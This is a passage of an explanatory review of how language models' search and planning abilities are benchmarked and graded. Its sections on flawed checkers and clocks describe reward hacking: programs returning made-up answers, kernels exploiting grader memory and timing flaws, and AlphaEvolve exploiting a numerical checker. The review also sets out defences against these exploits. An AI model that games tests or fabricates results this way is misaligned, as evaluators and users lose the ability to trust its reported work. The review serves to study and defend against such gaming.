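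Some programs made up answers, even under the basic prompt. When GPT-5.3-Codex's program for packing squares into a larger square reached its limit on search steps, it returned a list that put every square in the same corner. DeepSeek-V3.2's program for a chess problem fell back on listing the cells row by row, with a comment that included the words "hope for the best". If both programs had reported failure instead, their marks for correctness would have been the same and their fidelity would have been higher.

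The study's instructions may have allowed this. Wang and colleagues write that they banned internal time and step limits, but the instruction they print for plain Python covers only time limits, and both of these programs counted steps. The repair process may also have favoured made-up answers. A program that crashed, returned the wrong format or took more than 30 seconds on a harder instance went back to the language model for revision, up to four times. These tests didn't check whether the answer was right, so a program that quickly returned nonsense in the right format could pass, while one still searching after 30 seconds went back.

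Wang and colleagues had more success with another control, which banned OR-Tools programs from falling back on other methods and told the models to raise an error if OR-Tools was unavailable. Without it, the models often wrote programs that switched to hand-written Python if the solver failed, so the "OR-Tools" score would have included results from a different method.

### Flaws in checkers and clocks

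In that study, the checker rejected the wrong answers. A flawed grader can reward them instead, and exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. Many of the documented cases involve kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Writing a kernel is not a search problem, but the grading is similar, since the grader compares the kernel's output with a reference program's and times both.

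In February 2025, Sakana AI published a system that uses language models to write kernels and revise them repeatedly. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark, 186 of the system's kernels were at least as fast as the original code, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those, and that some were more than 50 times as fast. Outsiders failed to confirm the gains, and within days the company admitted that the system had found a flaw in how the grader handled memory. According to the company's statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the flaw let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases.

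Flawed tasks can inflate an average speed-up. In the company's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. They report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks. If they excluded 40 of the 200, those 40 must have had an average speed-up of nearly 10 times.

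Some of these speed-ups are legitimate. Some of the original programs do work that doesn't affect the output, and a kernel that skips it still returns the right result. This is a normal way to make code faster, though a wasteful original makes the model look better than it is, as any slow reference does.

Because of a memory flaw in KernelBench, a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass. *Kevin* (2025) explains that the grader ran the reference program just before the tested kernel, so the kernel's output could land in memory that still held the reference's result. Running the tested kernel first fixed this. It can be hard to tell an exploit from an accident in such cases, because a kernel with an ordinary bug would have passed in the same way as one written to use the leftover result.

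*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a clearer example of an ordinary bug. KernelBench marked one kernel correct even though its parallel parts could read each other's results before they were ready. Such a kernel may pass a test and later return the wrong output.

Programs can also exploit flaws in how the grader measures time. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a system that learned to write code by trial and error, with measured speed as its reward. It learned to write code that did some of its work where the timer missed it, so the grader recorded an 18-fold speed-up although the computation was no faster. A grader can prevent this by stopping the clock only when the processor has finished everything the code started.

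Fixes like these rarely eliminate exploits. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that after they fixed the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect.

The problem was still common in 2026. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 235 kernel tasks for the chip company NVIDIA and flagged 14.5% of its submissions as attempts to game the grader. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents and found that leading models could get past the checker without doing the work in 323 (16%). This second figure counts tasks with an exploitable checker rather than attempts to cheat, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

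### Scores that are too good

The search for new mathematical objects is closer to the problems in SearchBench. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They sometimes saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited a weakness in the checker instead of finding a real solution.

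In one problem, the aim was to find a function $f$ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}.$$

The numerator measures the smallest overlap between $f$ and a shifted copy of itself. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The checker estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function for which the estimates were so badly wrong that the score was impossibly high.

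As a simpler example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it equals zero at all 11 points, but it is negative everywhere between them. Testing more points would catch this function, but another could still be negative between the new points.

Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The checker can then calculate the integrals from a finite number of values, with no unchecked gaps between them. They haven't tried this on the same problem, but it worked well on several related ones.

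The fault was easy to notice because the score broke a proved limit, as a cost below a proved optimum would. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed, because the best known function had a ratio of about 0.37 and a false score of 0.40 would have looked like a real improvement.

Perfect scores also need checking. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another study with AlphaEvolve, some apparently perfect results came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring. The system's tools for displaying results helped reveal these problems.

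### Defences and what they cost

The most basic defence against a false running time is to time the program from outside it. Lin and colleagues run each kernel in a separate process, hold the processor at a fixed speed and clear its fast memory between runs. The separate process also stops a program from changing the timer or reading the reference's results. Running separate processes takes extra computing time, and on very short runs the startup delay can be much longer than the running time being measured.

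For kernels, Lin and colleagues also calculate how fast the hardware could possibly do the work. In its simplest form, the limit is

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right).$$

A processor that can move 8 trillion bytes per second needs at least a millisecond to read 8 billion bytes. If the grader records a tenth of a millisecond, the program didn't read all its input or the clock is wrong. A minimum runtime based on arithmetic is less certain, because a better algorithm may need fewer operations than the reference solution. Search problems have no comparable limit, since a good heuristic can avoid most of the search.

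Recomputing the score from the returned answer prevents a program from claiming a good result it didn't achieve. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), for example, a program that places circles returns only the centres, and the grader works out the radius. Recomputing the score takes almost no time for coins or routes, but for some mathematical objects it is the slowest part of the process. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) used AlphaEvolve itself to make one checker as much as 10,000 times faster. A faster checker written by an AI system could have flaws, so it is sensible to test the final answers again with the slow version.

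Exact arithmetic removes the small tolerances that a program could exploit. When costs are whole numbers or fractions, its only drawback is a slower calculation. Geometric problems take more work. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The positions it computed left a total overlap of less than about $10^{-20}$, so Georgiev and colleagues relied on a mathematical argument that an arrangement this close to valid can be turned into an exact one. Each new type of problem may need its own argument.

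Unseen instances catch programs that fit only the published tests. Lange and colleagues' revised kernel benchmark, for example, varies the inputs and starting values. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses hidden tasks to measure the problem, by comparing them with the cheaper test scores that the agents could see. The benchmark's authors have to generate the new instances, solve them and keep them secret. Even then, a rare error can escape. If a shortcut fails on a share $p$ of instances, the chance that $n$ random instances all miss it is

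$$(1-p)^n.$$

A shortcut that fails on 1% of instances has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 random instances. Testing instances where the shortcut should fail, such as a target of 17 for the pruning program, is much more efficient, but the tester must already suspect the shortcut.

Reading the code can raise that suspicion. It would reveal the made-up square packing at once, but *CUDA-L1* notes that finding exploits often takes careful human inspection. Experts are expensive, and automated checks make mistakes. Lange and colleagues tuned language models to spot three kinds of error in kernels, and the models judged 73% to 82% of cases correctly. With only 30 kernels for each kind of error, the margin of error is roughly 15 points. Wang and colleagues searched programs for suspicious patterns, including comments that mention a "tight bound", but a pattern can't show whether the bound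 is valid.

Benchmark designers can also look for exploits before publishing. Lin and colleagues ran their AI system on every candidate task and dropped those where the system gained speed from an ambiguity in the task. Zhong and colleagues also automate the repairs, using a "hacker–fixer loop" that alternates between attacking a checker and strengthening it. The loop catches only exploits that the attacking model can find, so the checker may need another round when a stronger model is released.

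Finally, the rules should state which shortcuts count as cheating, because the code alone may not settle it. The specification of *CANN Bench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, allows a kernel to use low-level building blocks but not to pass the whole task to an existing library. Wang and colleagues' study needed a similar rule because one version of its prompt asks for a program that calls OR-Tools, but such a program breaks the rules of the plain Python version, even if it returns the same optimal answer.

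## From a grade to a claim about ability

A grade describes particular answers to particular instances. Researchers usually want to say something broader, such as that a model can or can't search, and this takes extra assumptions. To get from "the answers failed" to "the model can't search", all of these must be true:

1. The instances have solutions.
2. The prompt states what the checker tests.
3. A complete answer fits in the space allowed.
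4. The checker gives the right verdicts.
5. The model went wrong in the search itself, not in reading the problem or writing down the result.
6. There are enough results, and they are independent enough, to rule out bad luck.

*The Illusion of Thinking* had trouble with the first three, and the missing start square in GPT-4's SearchBench routes is a failure of the fifth.

### Testing the premises on nine puzzles

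*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, without tools, on nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. The average pass rate across all models fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. The paper attributes the failures to "fundamental limitations" in tracking states, enforcing constraints and planning.

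One of the puzzles is satisfiability, the true-or-false formula problem that includes 3-SAT. Random formulas are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, but roughly half of the large ones at that ratio have no solution. The checker passes only a satisfying assignment, so no model could pass on those formulas. GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels, which shows that the instances were solvable, whichever model attempted them. No model passed the hardest water-jug level or any Sudoku above the easiest level, so those instances need a separate check that a solution exists.

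The second premise is doubtful for the river crossing with actors and agents. The paper's formal definition tests who is on each bank after a trip, but the checker also tests who is in the boat. If an actor crosses with another actor's agent to join their own agent on the other bank, the move satisfies the definition but fails the check. Unless the prompt says that the rule also applies in the boat, the grade penalises the model for breaking a rule it wasn't given.

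As for the third premise, Utsho and colleagues count incomplete or unreadable outputs as "collapses", separately from wrong answers. They also use "collapse" for a sharp fall in accuracy as puzzles get harder. Collapses in the first sense make up nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's results and almost none of GPT-5 Pro's. A model that doesn't finish its answer may or may not have been searching well.

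The checkers mostly look sound. In the puzzle where red and blue pieces swap sides, the rules allow a jump only over an opposing piece, while the checker allows a jump over any piece. This is harmless because no list of moves that includes a jump over a piece of the same colour can reach the goal. Such a jump leaves the gap behind two adjacent pieces of the same colour, and the opposing pieces in front can never get past them. The checkers would also correctly reject two of the paper's own worked examples, which stop one move short of the goal.

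The Sudoku results are the weakest evidence about search. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking passed even the easiest level, which the paper describes as a "formatting sanity check". The prompt gives the grid as a string of 81 characters and requires the answer in the same form, so dropping one character shifts everything after it. GPT-5 Pro's perfect record on satisfiability, which also has many interacting constraints, makes a problem with the format more likely. Printing the grid as nine rows would be an easy way to test this.

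The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind each result. If each model had one run per puzzle and level, it would have about 50 results, and the 95% margin of error on GPT-5 Pro's 80% would be about 11 points. That would be precise enough to distinguish GPT-5 Pro from the weakest models, but not from Gemini 3 Pro.

Even when all six premises hold, a model that fails under one set of conditions might succeed under others. Utsho and colleagues conclude that larger token budgets alone won't produce reliable reasoning, but they didn't raise the budgets as the puzzles got harder. A failure to search can also come from the training data rather than from a limit of the transformer design that large language models use. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes small transformers that learned to search for connections in a network when the training data had the right mix of examples.

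### When the answers pass

Conversely, a model's answers can pass for four main reasons other than its ability to search. The model may have recalled a known solution, the instances may have been easy, the checker may have been lenient, or a program may have done the searching.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports the best recent test, which used 360 newly generated planning tasks in eight domains. The models had no tools, and the VAL simulator, which Huang and Zhang also used, checked every plan, so outside help and a lenient checker are unlikely to explain the models' scores. Any valid plan counted, whatever its length. In the paper's current version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planning program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with 30 minutes per task.

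To test for recall, they also replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the domains from their structure. Each domain has 45 tasks:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | Recognised when scrambled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (paint floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
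| Sokoban (push boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (collect data on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

Gemini probably didn't rely on recognising the domains, because scrambling hurt it no more where it didn't recognise them. It lost seven tasks in the recognised group and seven in the other, which was larger to begin with. It probably didn't recall whole answers either, because the tasks were new.

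It is harder to rule out that Gemini was recalling a method. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and needs almost no search, though doing it for hundreds of blocks takes great accuracy. Gemini's overall lead also depends on Childsnack and Spanner, two domains with repetitive patterns of action. Without them, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 to 156. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable and no simple recipe works, Gemini solved 15 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 22. The results are strong evidence that the model can plan, but weaker evidence that it can search as well as a planning program.

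Easy instances can hide poor searching in another way. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, imagine a model searching a tree in which every step offers two branches. At each step it explores both branches with probability $q$ and otherwise overlooks one. If the tree has depth $d$ and contains $m$ solutions, they give the chance of finding at least one as

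$$P = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m.$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.99 and there are ten solutions. The chance of success is 99% at depth 101, 40% at depth 301 and 6% at depth 501. A benchmark that stopped at depth 100 would make this model look almost perfect. With only one solution, its success rate at depth 101 would already be down to 37%. (The formula treats the solutions as independent. In a real tree, solutions that share early branches are lost together, so the decline would start sooner.)

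### Who did the searching

When the answer comes from code, the credit depends on which part of the work the model did:

| What the model returns | What the model had to work out | What does the searching |
|---|---|---|
| Moves or values in text | Everything | The model |
| A complete search program | States, rules, goal, heuristic and algorithm | The program |
| Components for a search | Possible next states and the goal test | A standard algorithm |
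| A formal model | Variables, constraints and objective | A solver |

Katz and colleagues favour the third form because it can make the search sound, meaning that it returns only real solutions, and complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists. They object that popular methods that call the language model throughout the search give up both properties. As with a solver, the guarantee covers only the problem as the model coded it.

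Lu and colleagues instead want to know whether the model itself explores possibilities in an orderly way, backing out of dead ends without forgetting what it has tried. A perfect score from a program that calls a standard algorithm would be little evidence of this ability.

Programs can reasonably count as evidence of search ability, because to write one a model has to decide what a state is, translate every rule and find a strategy that works from any position. That is arguably harder than solving one instance. A person given the problem with 36 taxed coins and a computer would also write a program. But SearchBench is meant to test "non-linear reasoning", meaning the exploring and backtracking that a model has to do when it answers in text. When the model writes a program, Python does that part. Standard search algorithms are in textbooks, so a pass may show only that the model translated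 the rules correctly.

A model can be much better at one kind of answer than at the other. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares how models do when they write plans directly and when they work in a system that formalises the task for a planning program. On four sets of planning problems, GPT-5.4 with this system solved every task in three sets and over 90% in the fourth, but did much worse alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. Judged only by their scores with the planner, the two models would look almost equally good at planning.

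Code also helped GPT-5 on the puzzles of Srivastava and colleagues, who report gains of 44.2% on the Tower of Hanoi and the queens puzzle and 54.9% on Sudoku. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model on research-level mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of 100 questions with web search but no code, and 90 when it could run code. The second run also used a higher effort setting, so code may not explain the whole gain. In the first run, the model gave no answer to 16 questions, often because it had used up its tokens on repeated web searches.

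Some puzzles stay hard even when a model can run code. In *Codoku* (2026), models fill in the missing parts of a small program, working as coding agents that can run code, call the solution checker and write their own search. Five leading models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles and at most 54% of the large ones. An agent could in principle try every filling until one passed, so part of the skill is reasoning about the program well enough to rule out most fillings without trying them.

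### Grading the process

Grading the steps as well as the answer could show whether a model searched well or got lucky. Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

- Every step leads to a state that is directly reachable from the one before.
- The exploration reaches a goal.
- Every state in it helps to find a goal or to rule out a dead end.

They describe eight kinds of error, including skipping part of the search, backtracking to the wrong place and giving a conclusion that doesn't match the preceding work. In one example, the model has to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It tries 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 several times, getting 19 each time, before it finds 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). A grader that checked only the final answer would give this response full marks.

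Taken literally, the definition excludes A*, the algorithm used to compute SearchBench's reference costs. In the coin example, A* extended [5] and then went back to [3], which can't be reached from [5] by picking another coin. The definition also requires a goal, so a thorough search that correctly concludes there is no solution doesn't count as systematic. A process grader built on this definition would score one style of search above others that work just as well or better.

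It is also hard to read the steps reliably. Lu and colleagues told the models to write their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could audit it, but the format may change how a model reasons or reduce its accuracy. Their main experiment also has the same length problem as the Tower of Hanoi. The models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, and coverage fell as the number of orderings grew. Seven items have 5,040 orderings. At ten tokens each, the list alone would take about 50,000 tokens, which exceeds the 32,768-token limit for the three smallest models in the study.

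Grading can also reward reasoning that merely sounds good. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems in combinatorics, warns that a fluent proof can earn high marks without producing the object it claims exists. For problems that ask for a construction, the score therefore depends on a program that checks the object itself. GPT-5.5, the best model, scored 65.4% overall.

A safer approach is to report process scores alongside the result. *TsuGO* (2026) does this for problems in the board game Go, scoring accuracy and search efficiency separately.

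Researchers can also break a planning task into smaller questions with answers that a program can check. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed answers from small open models to 1,040 such questions of eight kinds. The results fitted two abilities better than one. The first is judging single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what state it leads to. The second is judging the whole space of possibilities, such as whether a goal can be reached at all. In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances for the two abilities:

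$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulties, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. A model with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 gets the question right only 18% of the time, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. There is modest evidence for two abilities. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of unseen results correctly, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability version.

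Huang and colleagues also tested whether better record-keeping would help by giving the models files for listing the states still to explore, those already visited and the dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning, so forgetting where they had been was probably not their main problem.

Another experiment suggests that a model's answers can understate what it has worked out. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, while the models' stated judgements were right only 50%. But only the classifier was trained on this exact task, so some of the gap may reflect what it learned in training.

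### Do altered rules prevent recall?

How well SearchBench's altered rules prevent recall depends on how much they change the problem. Relabelling the tiles in its sliding puzzle from largest to smallest gives the ordinary puzzle with a different target arrangement. A model that remembers a standard solver needs to change little more than the goal, which is the part GPT-4 most often got wrong. The order rule in the coin problem changes which sequences are legal, so a remembered program needs more rewriting.

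The protection also weakens with time. Hugging Face has hosted the 1,107 fixed instances since 2024, and the paper's appendix prints GPT-4's A* programs for two instances of each type. Later models' training data may include both. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* raises the same concern about its own questions, which became public in June 2026, before the release of the newest models it tested. It therefore presents its results with their dates, rather than a single score, as its main finding.

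SearchBench's generators can produce new instances, which prevents models from recalling specific answers. Srivastava and colleagues also generate their puzzles, from a space of more than $10^{15}$ instances, and found that web search improved GPT-5's results by only 0.2% to 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model couldn't look the answers up. But it could still have recalled a method, because one remembered program can solve every instance of a type. Testing for that requires puzzles with new rules, ideally alongside the classic version at the same difficulty, so that the difference between the two scores measures how much familiarity helps.

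### The human baseline

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that humans would score about 100% on SearchBench. They base this on how they set the difficulty of the instances and on two earlier studies of people solving classic puzzles. Those studies can't establish the figure, because the team changed the rules to make SearchBench's puzzles unlike the classic ones.

It is also unclear which grade the 100% refers to. Many people could probably find some legal set of coins that adds up to 229. Finding the subset with the lowest tax among billions by hand is much harder, and on some instances the reference solver needed almost ten minutes. People may well get close to 100% for correct answers and far less for optimal ones, which would make GPT-4's optimal rate of 28.6% look less poor.

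Human baselines can be measured. *A Comprehensive Behavioral Dataset for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* records attempts by more than 1,700 people on the 800 visual puzzles of ARC, a reasoning benchmark. A similar study of SearchBench could give people a sample of each problem type, grade their answers with the same checker, and report feasible, correct and optimal rates separately. It would need to state how long people had, whether they could use paper or a computer, and how many attempts they got. Without such a study, SearchBench results can be used to compare models with each other, but not to claim that models fall short of people.

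### Conclusions that newer models have overtaken

The SearchBench preprint concludes that even the strongest models almost completely fail in text. That was true of GPT-4, but o1-preview had already reached 18.6% in 2024. The preprint has no results for later models, so it doesn't show what current models would score.

Newer results on similar problems have overturned the broader claim that language models can't plan. Of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks with ordinary names, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Some older tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, a standard planning benchmark, have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps, while Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks.

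Models also no longer inevitably lose track during long sequences of moves. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan with 1,729 steps, nearly seven times as many as the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. The plan was for running a lift, where the steps follow a regular pattern, so it shows accuracy over a long answer more than skill at searching.

Utsho and colleagues' results are also ageing, since all six of their models date from 2025. Their finding that accuracy falls as puzzles grow still agrees with *Codoku*, where every model solved fewer large puzzles than small ones even with code. But the sizes at which earlier models failed have been poor predictors of the sizes at which later ones would.

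Conventional planners keep two advantages over language models. Corrêa and colleagues accepted plans of any length, but note that conventional planners are still decisively better when the plan has to be the shortest possible. The planners also ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds per task, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy.
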